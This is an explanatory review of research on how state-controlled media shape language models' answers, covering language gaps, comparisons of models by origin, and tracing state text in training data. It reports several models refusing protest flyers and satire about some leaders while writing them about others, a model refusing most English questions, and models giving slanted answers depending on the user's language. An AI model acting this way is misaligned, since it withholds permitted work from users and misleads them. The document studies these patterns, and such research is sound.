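Waight and colleagues had more reason to suspect that state media had influenced models' answers when they ran their language tests. They had already found Chinese state-coordinated text in training collections and shown that further training on such text made a small model more favourable to China's government, especially in Chinese. If commercial models had learned from similar text, their answers about China's leaders and institutions should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

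They put 70 questions about Chinese politics and 191 on other subjects to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair in a single language, without knowing which question had been asked in Chinese. On Chinese politics, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable 75.3% of the time. On the other subjects, they did so 52.8% of the time, which is no different from guessing. GPT-3.5 was therefore not simply more positive in Chinese on every subject.

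The researchers repeated the test with model judges and 828 questions about six countries. On China, the judges chose the answer to the Chinese prompt in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The percentage was higher for the larger model from each company. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but the results showed no clear pattern for the United States or Britain.

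Questions written by researchers may not resemble what people ask. Waight and colleagues therefore tested the four models on 822 real prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 questions from Baidu Zhidao and Zhihu, two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All of them mentioned Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party. The models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. The researchers also classified 98 WildChat conversations about Chinese politics. In 47% of them, users asked the chatbot to write something, often a school essay or a work document, while in 30% they asked for information or an opinion. Some of the slant may therefore end up in text that users pass on under their own names.

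To see whether China was a special case, the researchers studied 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. They chose this threshold to tie the text in each language to one country's media. It includes Vietnamese and Polish, for example, but excludes Arabic, which many countries share. The researchers asked about 134 questions on each country's government, institutions and leaders, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the Reporters Without Borders press freedom index.

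The less free a country's press, the more favourable the answers in its national language tended to be compared with those in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the national language were similar to those in English or more critical. Five other measures of media freedom gave similar results. The pattern was much weaker for questions about named leaders, particularly in the Claude models, which tend to avoid judging politicians.

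The researchers ran these tests between November 2023 and February 2025 on models that are now old, but their website has newer runs. *Model Audit* repeats the comparison of Chinese and English on nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All nine gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit*, which repeats the 37-country test, again found more favourable answers in the national language in countries where the press was less free.

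The new figures are not directly comparable with the old ones. Most of them come from a panel of six model judges, and they leave out any question that a model refused in either language, whereas refusals usually lost the comparison in the original tests. In the 37-country test, GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%, so its result covers only about two-thirds of the questions. If a model mostly refuses in one language, leaving those questions out could hide an important difference.

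### Gaps that come from mistakes

Training text can make a model's answers differ by language even when the sources are accurate. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked GPT-3.5 how many people were killed in each of 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds, chosen at random from a database of conflict events. They gave the date and place of each strike, and asked each question 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the group under attack.

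The death tolls were on average 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish, with margins of error of 11 and 12 percentage points. The model also denied the strike or described a different event more often in the attacker's language. When asked in Turkish about Turkish strikes, it often described how the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, killed 13 Turkish citizens in a cave in 2021. A smaller test of GPT-4, with ten strikes from each conflict, produced results in the same direction.

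The amount of text in each language probably doesn't explain the gap. In both conflicts, the model gave lower death tolls in the attacker's language, even though Hebrew has far fewer speakers than Arabic and Turkish has far more than Kurdish.

Steinert and Kazenwadel checked Arabic news reports from the days after the strikes to see whether press exaggeration could explain the higher Arabic figures. On average, the reported death tolls matched those in the conflict database, and GPT-3.5's Arabic figures were much higher than both. The model had probably confused the strikes with deadlier and better-known ones, or repeated totals for a whole campaign. Arabic text probably contains more about the deadliest attacks on Palestinians than Hebrew text does, so such confusion would raise the numbers more in Arabic.

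The researchers found a Turkish press report giving a death toll for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes. The lack of such reports may explain why the model, when asked in Turkish, so often denied a strike or described another event. A government could have encouraged this lack of reporting, though the study doesn't show that one did. The news archive had no Hebrew or Kurdish sources, so the researchers could not compare the two sides' coverage of the same conflict.

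### Translation and the user's nationality

The most basic alternative to a training-data explanation is that translation changed the question. Li and colleagues limited this risk by translating one sentence template into each language and inserting the names of the territory and the claimants. This kept the wording constant within each language, but could cause grammatical errors where names change their endings. For the 37-country test, Waight and colleagues translated sample questions into each language and back, and dropped countries whose languages GPT-4o handled poorly. They also translated the answers, which kept the judges from reacting to the language itself but could not make the original questions equivalent. Chupilkin relied on automatic checks, so statements are more likely to have become stronger or weaker in some of the 112 languages.

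Researchers can avoid most of the problem by using Chinese, which has two scripts. Mainland China uses Simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong mainly use Traditional ones. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) wrote the same questions in both scripts, with identical grammar and meaning. Many characters have different computer codes in the two scripts, so a model can tell the scripts apart and may associate them with different parts of its training text.

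In one example, Ahmed and colleagues asked ChatGPT about the Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim people in western China. The answer in Simplified Chinese described their religion, farming, music and festivals, and ended by mentioning "some tense relations" with Han Chinese. The answer in Traditional Chinese described surveillance, mass detention and genocide by the Chinese government. To compare answers on a larger scale, the researchers built a classifier that distinguishes censored from uncensored Chinese text with 91% accuracy, and used it alongside other measures.

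According to Lantern, a website that summarises research on censorship, the study tested seven models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and each showed censorship bias on at least one measure. Answers to Simplified Chinese prompts were more neutral and less opinionated, so much of the difference was an absence of criticism rather than open praise. A test that looked only for pro-government statements could miss this difference.

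Comparing the two scripts largely rules out translation as the cause, but the script also gives the model a clue about where the user lives. A model that has learned both accounts of Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region, might give a reader of Simplified characters the account it associates with people on the mainland. The slant would then depend on an inference about the user as well as on the content of the training text in each script.

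Models can adapt to a national point of view. GPT-4's answers about territories differed more when Li and colleagues told it to answer as a citizen of the claimant country. Because that instruction was explicit, the result doesn't show that the model guesses a user's nationality from language alone. Ahmed and colleagues also asked questions in English and requested answers in one of the Chinese scripts, which reduced the bias but did not remove it, according to Lantern. This suggests that the languages of both the question and the answer matter, but it doesn't rule out that the model guesses the user's nationality, because the requested script still hints at the user's background.

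A better test would vary the user's language and stated home separately. Researchers could have one user write in Chinese and mention living in Singapore, and another write in English and mention living in Beijing. If the answers followed the stated home rather than the language, adaptation to the user would be the better explanation.

### Post-training and ordinary differences in outlook

Post-training may also differ by language, for example if Chinese-speaking raters prefer a milder tone about China. Comparing languages in a finished chat model can't separate this from the effect of pretraining text. Models from several companies show similar patterns, so one company's habits are an unlikely explanation, but many companies could share the same habit. The best control is to repeat the comparison on base models. BLOOM's base versions showed a language gap in the BorderLines test, so a gap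 can appear without post-training.

Ordinary differences in outlook are harder to rule out because they also reach the model through its training text. People who write in Chinese may on average think better of China than people who write in English, even without pressure from the state. The 37-country test gives some evidence that this is not the whole explanation. If fondness for one's own country were enough, models should also describe Norway more favorably in Norwegian and Denmark more favorably in Danish, but the countries with the freest press showed no such effect.

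Waight and colleagues also asked about the United States and China in each of the 37 languages, to check whether some languages produce more favourable answers about any government. For these two countries, the link with press freedom mostly disappeared, although the languages of less free countries still tended to produce somewhat more favourable answers about China. To check whether the pattern came from English text being more favourable to free countries, rather than from text in the national language, they replaced English with Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language. The results were similar, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese.

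These controls don't isolate the effect of propaganda. Countries with a free press tend to differ in wealth, political system and attitudes to authority. A free press also publishes more criticism of its own government, partly because outlets compete for readers and negative news attracts them. The pattern could therefore come from critical journalism in free countries as much as from flattering coverage in unfree ones. Both would be effects of training text, but only the flattering coverage would show a state promoting itself.

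Even public opinion is hard to separate from state influence. If a government has controlled the news for decades, that control may have shaped some of what citizens sincerely believe and write online. Comparing languages can't separate their independent views from those that official media encouraged. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their studies has other possible explanations. Their case for state influence depends on combining the language gaps with two other findings, that training data contains state text and that state-scripted news had a stronger effect than other Chinese text in their training experiment.

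### Why equal answers would not clear the training data

A language gap is suggestive but inconclusive evidence of influence from training text. The absence of a gap says even less. Suppose a model's pro-China score in each language is the sum of a part c that all languages share and a part d that belongs to one language. The gap between Chinese and English is then

(c + d for Chinese) − (c + d for English) = d for Chinese − d for English.

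The shared part cancels, so anything that moves every language by the same amount has no effect on the gap.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers about China were strongly favourable in English as well as Chinese, so the small gap between them doesn't show that state media barely affected the model. In *Model Audit*, the judges found its Chinese-prompted answers more favourable in 59% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no gap. But its English answers described China's political system as a "whole-process people's democracy", an official Chinese phrase. *Cross-Model Audit*, which compares different models' answers in the same language, ranks DeepSeek V4 Pro as the most favourable to China of nine models in both Chinese and English.

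The same limit applies to the Ukraine results. Differences between languages can't explain why all 112 leaned towards Ukraine. Both the large amount of English training text and post-training could have caused the shared lean. It may also partly reflect the facts, since one of the pro-Ukrainian statements appeals to the country's internationally recognised borders.

A developer could also remove a language gap without removing its cause. Waight and colleagues point out that a company could have its system translate every question behind the scenes, or fine-tune the model until its answers matched across languages. If the system translated everything into English, users in every country would get answers with the same slant as the English ones, and comparing languages would not reveal it.

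## Comparing models built in different countries

Asking different models the same question in one language can reveal a lean that comparing answers across languages misses, such as DeepSeek's favourable English-language account of China's political system. If the answers differ between American and Chinese models, for example, researchers have found that a model's stance is associated with its origin, but not what causes the difference.

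A Chinese developer probably collects more Chinese text than an American one, and its staff may bring different assumptions to post-training. It also has more customers in China to please, and it must obey Chinese law. The gap between the two countries' models is therefore

S(Chinese data, post-training, market and law) − S(American data, post-training, market and law).

All four factors change together, so the gap alone can't show how much each one contributed. Testing more Chinese and American models makes the estimate of the gap more precise but doesn't separate the factors. Models from other places would help more. For example, a Taiwanese developer also serves Chinese speakers but does not answer to regulators in Beijing.

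### Disputes between the United States and China

Maarten Buyl and colleagues published *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* in the journal npj Artificial Intelligence in 2026. According to Guey and colleagues, the study found that models inherit leanings typical of the region where their creators work, and that their ideology also differs between English and Chinese prompts.

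Guey and colleagues tested whether such a link remains under balanced keying, which pairs each claim with its reverse to cancel out a model's habit of agreeing. They tested five Chinese models, five American models and one from Mistral on seven topics, in English and Mandarin. They repeated every version 64 times, which produced 11 × 7 × 2 × 2 × 64 = 19,712 responses. On a scale from −2 (most pro-Chinese) to +2 (most pro-American), the Chinese models averaged −0.75 and the American models 0.12.

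Every Chinese model scored below every American one. Ten models can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, and only two of those put the five highest scores in one group, so the probability of complete separation by chance is 2/252, or about 0.008. This calculation treats the models as independent, although two of the five American models came from OpenAI.

After a correction for the number of tests, four of the Chinese models still leaned measurably towards China, while no American model leaned measurably either way. The gap between the Chinese and American models depended heavily on the topic.

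| Topic | American models | Chinese models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 0.82 | −0.68 | 1.50 |
| Xinjiang | 0.19 | −0.99 | 1.18 |
| South China Sea | 0.14 | −0.94 | 1.08 |
| Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme | 0.23 | −0.72 | 0.95 |
| Technology and semiconductors | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.84 |
| Trade and tariffs | −0.39 | −0.77 | 0.38 |
| The dollar's dominance | −1.02 | −1.16 | 0.14 |

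American models favoured the Chinese side on questions about the dollar almost as much as Chinese models did, and Chinese models were neutral on technology. A general loyalty to the home state would not produce such an uneven pattern. The gap between American and Chinese models was widest on sovereignty, where official Chinese wording is probably most uniform and Chinese regulators are probably least tolerant, so training text and law could each explain the pattern.

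Language mattered about as much as origin. All 11 models leaned further towards China in Mandarin than in English. The average shift was 0.84 points, close to the 0.87-point gap between Chinese and American models. Guey and colleagues describe origin, language and topic as three near-equal, additive factors. If the effects of origin and language add up, a Chinese model asked in Mandarin should score about 1.7 points closer to China than an American model asked in English. The researchers also ran the test in Portuguese to see whether any language other than English would have the same effect, but it moved scores towards China by only 0.12 points.

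In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) found that the effects of a model's country of origin and the prompt's language were not simply additive. They studied what models write when a user asks for help with a letter, a report or the plot of a novel. They took 30 issues about China from American news outlets and 30 about the United States from Chinese ones, and gave each of four models 36,000 prompts in English and Chinese. A fifth model then classified each text by its stance on the issue.

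On the American issues, about 19% of the texts DeepSeek and Qwen wrote in English were mostly or wholly critical, compared with 30% of those they wrote in Chinese. The two American models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama, were slightly less critical in Chinese than in English. The effect of language therefore depended on who built the model. DeepSeek and Qwen may have learned from Chinese text that the American developers lacked, or their post-training in Chinese may have differed.

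Lim and Röttger compared the overall effects of language and country of origin on the mix of stances using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. Switching the language produced a divergence of 0.066 on average, and switching the country of origin produced one of 0.056. Language tended to matter more on Chinese issues and origin more on American ones.

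The list of American issues is a poor measure of support for the United States, because it includes closer cooperation between China and Russia against the United States, and a text favouring that cooperation supports China. Lim and Röttger treat their results on origin as purely descriptive because they could not separate a model's origin from its training text and post-training.

### Tests by the American government

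CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has also compared Chinese and American models. It asks them a set of questions and calculates the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that their answers match. In November 2025 it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model matched about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and less in Spanish and Arabic. Its score in Chinese was about the same as that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, which CAISI called the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

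Two months earlier, CAISI had reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models. In one dataset, DeepSeek V3.1 matched 5% of the talking points in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. These figures are not comparable with Kimi's because CAISI added questions before testing Kimi.

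CAISI's reports on several newer Chinese models contain no such scores. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking, software engineering, science, reasoning and mathematics. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers capabilities, security and safeguards, while *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. It is therefore unclear whether the gap CAISI found in 2025 has grown or shrunk.

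CAISI is also part of a government that treats China as a rival. When it released the DeepSeek report, the US Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, described it as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". That doesn't make its numbers wrong. Guey and colleagues also found that Chinese models lean towards China, and four of those five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

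The larger problem is that the score counts only the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, so a model that repeated every position of the American government could still score close to zero. The results show that Chinese models repeat Chinese official claims more often than American models do, but not whether American models do the same with the American government's claims.

### The war in Ukraine

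Questions about Ukraine allow researchers to include Russian models in the comparison and to test Chinese models on a dispute to which China is not a party. In January 2026, the organisation Policy Genome published an EU-funded audit of six models, which is described in *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026). Euronews (2026) lists the models as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Alice, the assistant of the Russian company Yandex. The audit used seven questions tied to Russian disinformation, such as whether the massacre of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha was staged.

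According to Samokhodskyi, Policy Genome's founder, Alice answered in Russian that Ukraine had started the war with Western backing and that the massacre was staged. Respublica, a Lithuanian news site, reports that in a test on seven Kremlin narratives, Alice repeated state propaganda in 86% of its Russian answers and refused to answer 86% of the time in English. If Alice was tested once on each question, both figures would represent six out of seven responses.

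An English-only comparison would have recorded Alice as evasive and missed its pro-Kremlin answers. The refusals may also have come from a filter in Yandex's service rather than from the model. Because Alice was the only Russian system in the audit, its answers could reflect Russian law, the Russian text it was trained on, or a choice by Yandex.

DeepSeek's answers also depended on the language. Sarah Cook, a researcher who wrote about the audit for the think tank CEPA, says that the answers were largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but that several in Russian endorsed Kremlin talking points or added misleading details. Chinese origin alone doesn't explain that pattern, because the developer was the same in all three languages. DeepSeek may have learned the Kremlin's claims from Russian text, as a model from any country could.

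Other tests on Ukraine found small or inconsistent differences between models from different countries. Scroll.media's *27 AI Models Tested on Ukraine* reports a test of 2,803 questions in English. On average, 22.1% of the Chinese models' answers were pro-Ukrainian, compared with 25.4% for American models and 30.8% for Canadian ones. The American average was closer to the Chinese average than to the Canadian one, even though the United States has far more in common politically with Canada than with China.

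Russia Matters put nine questions to chatbots from five countries on a single day in July 2026. When asked in what year the war in Ukraine began, the Russian chatbot Alice gave the same date in February 2022 as most Western chatbots, including Claude and Mistral's. Only Lapathoniia, a Ukrainian chatbot, answered 2014, which is Ukraine's official position.

### Votes at the United Nations

*Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, Chupilkin's study of United Nations votes, found almost the opposite of a national gap. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet, Gemini and DeepSeek each read 5,555 General Assembly resolutions, adopted between 1946 and 2025, on which states had disagreed. The prompt told the models to judge only the content and not to assume that they represented any country, and they had to answer support, abstain or oppose.

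The simplest way to compare a model with a state is to count support as 1, abstention as 0 and opposition as −1, and then to calculate

agreement = 1 − (sum of squared differences between their votes) / (4 × number of votes).

The agreement score is 1 for identical voting records and 0 for records that are always opposed. A model can score high by supporting every resolution, whatever its political leanings. China supported 84.8% of the resolutions it voted on, so a model that supported all of them would score at least 0.85 with China. GPT-5 supported 97.3%, and its agreement with China from 2001 to 2025 was 0.89, higher than with any other permanent member of the Security Council.

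Chupilkin therefore relied mainly on a method that political scientists use for states. It gives each state or model a position θ and each resolution a weight β, and assumes that

inclination to support = β × θ + random variation.

Resolutions get more weight when they divide states along consistent lines. The positions average 0 across all states and years, with a standard deviation of 1, and the United States is at the high end.

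| Model | Supported, all resolutions | Supported, where the US voted no and China and Russia yes | Average position, 2001–2025 | Distance from the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | 96.1% | −0.17 | 2.41 |
| Gemini | 88.5% | 83.4% | −0.03 | 2.27 |
| Claude Sonnet | 77.8% | 65.2% | 0.24 | 2.01 |
| DeepSeek | 37.8% | 36.1% | 0.79 | 1.46 |

All four models were farther from the United States than from any other permanent member. The three American models were closest to Russia, and DeepSeek, the Chinese one, was closest to France.

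GPT-5, Gemini and Claude Sonnet were close to Russia and far from the United States mainly because all three were near the average. The positions and distances in the table imply that the United States is at about 2.24, more than two standard deviations from the average, while Russia is only slightly above zero.

The wording of the resolutions also matters. In 2020, 187 states voted for a resolution on the right to food, and two, including the United States, voted against it. All four models supported it. The text calls hunger "an outrage and a violation of human dignity", but it also contains provisions on trade and technology transfer. A government may vote against the resolution because of those provisions, while a model that bases its answer on the text's principles will probably support it.

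DeepSeek's position near France may reflect a general tendency to reject resolutions more than sympathy for the West. It opposed 45% of all the resolutions and nearly the same share, 47%, of those that the United States opposed and China and Russia supported. The method corrects for differences between resolutions but not for a model's tendency to answer yes or no, and there were no reversed resolutions that could have revealed this tendency.

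### One policy with four different backers

On another task, models from the same four families favoured the United States. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, had them rate two international policies from 0 to 100, a shared digital platform for customs and a shared platform for reporting cyberattacks. Only the named backer changed between versions of the text, and it was the United States, the European Union, China or Russia. Each model rated every combination ten times. In a second round, it also had to justify its rating briefly.

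| Model | US minus China, rating only | US minus China, with justification | US minus Russia, rating only | US minus Russia, with justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 12.0 | 17.3 | 16.5 |
| Claude Sonnet | 17.5 | 18.1 | 15.1 | 22.6 |
| Gemini | 35.1 | 15.8 | 48.8 | 32.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0.4 | 13.3 | 4.2 | 27.0 |

When the models gave only a number, the country where a model was built seemed to affect its ratings. The three American models rated a policy lower if China or Russia backed it, while DeepSeek treated all four backers about equally. This difference between the models largely disappeared when they had to justify their ratings. DeepSeek then rated policies 13 points higher with American backing than with Chinese backing, a slightly larger gap than GPT-5's.

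DeepSeek's justifications included warnings that support from China could raise concerns about data sharing and that support from Russia "may signal ulterior motives". DeepSeek may have learned these concerns from the same English-language writing as its American rivals and used them only when it had to give reasons. The experiment did not test where the models' judgements came from, so it can't confirm this.

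A lower rating can also reflect a practical concern rather than prejudice, since distrust of a backer can make a policy harder to carry out, especially when the policy involves sharing sensitive information. Claude Sonnet's ratings partly fit this explanation. Without justifications, it marked China down by 8 points on the customs platform but by about 27 on the platform for cyberattacks. Gemini, however, marked China down by 27.5 points even on customs.

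### Why the task changes the result

GPT-5's positions were far from those of the United States in the UN test, yet it preferred American-backed policies in the endorsement test. Both results can be right, because the tasks draw on different things the model has learned. The model can judge a resolution on hunger or disarmament on general principles, and the prompt didn't show how each government had voted. An endorsement adds a country's name to an ordinary policy, so the model can draw on what it has read about that country's reputation.

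Researchers could test this explanation by adding the votes of the United States and China to the UN prompt. If GPT-5 then supported fewer of the resolutions China backed, the country names would explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. If its answers stayed the same, the subject matter or the form of the answer would be a more likely cause.

Unlike both tasks, questions about named disputes such as Taiwan require the model to choose between positions that governments and journalists have argued over many times, often in fixed phrases. The official phrases differ between countries and languages, so the choice of training text should matter more here than on a resolution about rural poverty. In Guey and colleagues' test, the gap between American and Chinese models was more than ten times as large on Taiwan as on the dollar, although the questions had the same format.

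Regulation can also influence a model's answers about its home government, since a regulator has much more reason to care what a chatbot tells citizens about the ruling party than how it would vote on an old UN resolution. Cook reports that researchers who prompted Qwen to reveal its reasoning found a directive to keep answers on China "positive and constructive, avoid criticism, and emphasize achievements", and a directive to stay "neutral and objective" on the United States. A model's description of its own instructions can be wrong, so this is weaker evidence than a document from the developer.

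DeepSeek can repeat official phrases about China's political system and still differ sharply from China on UN resolutions, of which it supported less than half the share that China did. Testing a model on one kind of question doesn't show that it favors a country's positions in general, and a researcher who wants to detect pressure from a home government should ask the model directly about that government.

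### Differences within one country

Models built in the same country often take different stances, so a developer's country does not by itself determine its model's stance. In Guey and colleagues' test, the American models ranged from −0.28 for Gemini to 0.52 for GPT-4o-mini, and the Chinese ones from −1.19 for DeepSeek to −0.35 for GLM. Each range was almost as wide as the gap between the two countries' averages. GLM's score was 0.07 from Gemini's but 0.84 from DeepSeek's.

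Lim and Röttger's figures for American and Chinese models also overlap. When they asked in English about issues concerning China, GPT-4o-mini wrote critical texts 33% of the time and Llama 40%, compared with 34% for DeepSeek and 27% for Qwen. In Bladon and Bent's forced-choice test, two chat models from Chinese companies leaned in opposite directions, Qwen towards China and Yi away from it.

American models also differ in how willing they are to criticise foreign leaders. Osmonbekov's Fortune article *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (2026) reported that several of them refuse to criticise some authoritarian rulers. The finding comes from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), which tested ten models, including one from Meta and two from DeepSeek. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about content.

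The Board chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). It asked each model in English for protest flyers and satirical poems about each place's leaders and institutions. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the first group and 14% about the second. The Board sent the requests from Australia through cloud services based mainly in the United States and switched off the services' extra content filters, so the refusals probably came from the models themselves.

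Counting only refusals would make these models look much friendlier to authoritarian governments than their opinions do, because a model can refuse to write a flyer against Xi Jinping without supporting him. The Board also asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user should support a government. When the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting the governments of the freer places. They were also more likely to advise against joining protests in the restrictive ones, but often because of the danger to the protester.

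The Board could not determine the cause. Models may have learned from their training text that criticism of a king is a crime in Thailand, or post-training may have taught them to avoid anything that could get a user into trouble. Gemini 3 Pro's refusal to produce a flyer about the king referred to Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy, but the Board warns that a model's stated reasons are not a reliable guide to why it refused. Some refusals cited a policy against criticising named leaders, yet the same models then produced the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump.

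The figures Osmonbekov reported for individual models make American origin an even less likely explanation. Claude Sonnet refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi and produced all five against Trump. Llama 4 Maverick also refused every flyer against Xi but wrote every one against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for flyers or poems about the ten places.

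Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused three of the five flyers against Xi and all five against Cambodia's king, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash, like Grok, refused nothing. The two models share a developer, home state and laws, so the difference must come from something more specific, such as the data or post-training Google used for each.

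## Tracing state-controlled media in training and retrieved text

Researchers can test part of the training-data explanation by looking for a government's words in the web text that developers use. This is more direct than comparing finished models, which requires guessing about the training text. Much of the web text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that held more than 250 billion web pages by early 2024. Companies keep their training sets secret, but anyone can search the cleaned-up collections that research groups have published from the archive.

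One way to trace state media is to search for the web addresses of known outlets. Ahmed and colleagues searched Common Crawl for 326 Chinese government and state media sites and found content from 325 of them, according to Lantern. This method is quick, but it misses official articles copied onto other sites.

### Matching the text itself

Waight and colleagues looked for overlapping text instead. They started with 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that earlier research had identified as based on government scripts. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas and carries officially approved news. They then compared both sets with the 189.5 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open multilingual collection built from Common Crawl.

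The researchers broke each document into overlapping sequences of five words and measured how similar each pair of documents was. The measure, cosine similarity, is 0 when two documents share no sequences and 1 when they contain the same ones in the same proportions. If no sequence occurs twice in a document, it simplifies to

similarity = shared sequences / √(sequences in document A × sequences in document B).

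Suppose an official article has 400 sequences, a web page has 900, and they share 120. Their similarity is 120 / √(400 × 900) = 0.2, the lowest value the researchers counted as a match. A matched page may therefore contain less than a third of an official article, alongside advertisements and unrelated material.

Two research assistants read a sample of document pairs to check this threshold. For pairs with a similarity between 0.2 and 0.3, one judged that 85.6% involved copying, and the other 94.8%. The web page may have copied the official article, or both may have copied a third text.

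The search matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword, and it was highest for full meetings of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Documents about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate, so the high political rates don't simply reflect common Chinese phrases.

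Waight and colleagues point out that 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents hosted on Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison is uneven because it counts copies of state text on any site but Wikipedia's text only on its own site. When the researchers looked for copies of Wikipedia articles in the same way, they matched 0.13% of the documents, which makes state-coordinated text about 12 times as common as Wikipedia's.

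Only 12.2% of the matched documents came from a Chinese government site or one of the 3,383 Chinese news sites on the researchers' list, compared with 7.64% of all Chinese documents in CulturaX. The list probably misses some official sites, so the true share of matches may be somewhat higher. The sites with the most matches included the state news agency Xinhua and a site owned by the party's Beijing committee, but also the websites of a biotechnology company and a machinery manufacturer, and a site for reading fiction.

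Some of the matched pages contained passages from scripted news, though most did not reprint whole articles. The researchers think more of the pages used standard official phrases that had spread across the Chinese internet, so a match shows that a page contains the state's wording but not that an official put it there.

The 1.64% covers only text that the state scripted or curated. When the researchers instead used 7.2 million ordinary Xinhua articles and nearly 90,000 transcripts of state television news, the match rates were higher, even for football and the weather, which ordinary state news also covers.

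### Testing what commercial models have memorised

An open collection can't show what a company used to train its model. Waight and colleagues therefore tested whether commercial models could complete phrases typical of state-coordinated media. Models memorise only a small part of their training text, mostly passages that occur many times, so the researchers chose phrases that were common and distinctive. They selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated documents from other Chinese web pages, and about 1,000 typical of the other pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real one.

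They compared the two endings by edit distance, the number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. They divided this number by the length of the longer text and counted a phrase as memorised if the result was below 0.4. A model could get up to seven characters wrong in a 20-character ending, and the phrase would still count as memorised.

The five models, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases. They completed the state phrases at least as often as the general ones. With a stricter limit of 0.2, the rates for state phrases fell by about half.

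A model might also complete a phrase it has never seen if the opening has only one likely continuation. To check this, the researchers searched about 9.5 million CulturaX documents for each opening and recorded how it continued. They found only one continuation for 44% of the general phrases, compared with 6.5% of the state phrases. The state phrases were therefore harder to guess, which makes memorisation a better explanation for the models' success.

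The researchers also took a random three-sentence passage from each of 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day, and gave the five models the first half of each passage. The models produced 50 successful completions, covering 37 different passages. Claude Opus produced 26 and Claude Sonnet only one. Such long completions are rare, but they are stronger evidence that the models' training text included the articles themselves, or copies of them, rather than just common slogans.

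The companion page *Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models have memorised more of the 20-word phrases. It covers ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Changes in the test may explain part of the increase. The newer models could write answers up to four times as long, and the researchers looked for the best match anywhere in the answer, so longer answers gave more chances of a match. Comparing state phrases with general phrases in the same model avoids this problem, and the models still completed the state phrases more often.

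Memorised phrases suggest that a model learned from state-coordinated text, but they don't show that the text changed its stance. For example, several models completed a 2015 passage reporting that China's central bank had cut its benchmark lending rate to 5.1%. Completing it involves no opinion about China's government. A model could also recite a party slogan and still criticise the party when a user asks about it.

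The completion rates don't measure how much state text a model learned from, either. The researchers chose phrases that a model was likely to have memorised, so the rates would be much lower for random sentences. A low rate doesn't rule out heavy exposure, because models can reproduce only a small share of their training text. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate of 1% for GPT-J, an older open-weight model. To find out whether exposure changes a stance, researchers have to train a model on the text and compare its answers with and without that training.

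### State media from 136 countries

Scripted articles are hard to identify outside China, so a worldwide count has to rely on web addresses. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) introduced WorldStateMedia, a collection of 118 million articles in 114 languages. They took the names of state media companies from State Media Monitor, a database that rates each company's funding, ownership and editorial control. They extracted every page from those companies' sites that appeared in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open training collections built from Common Crawl.

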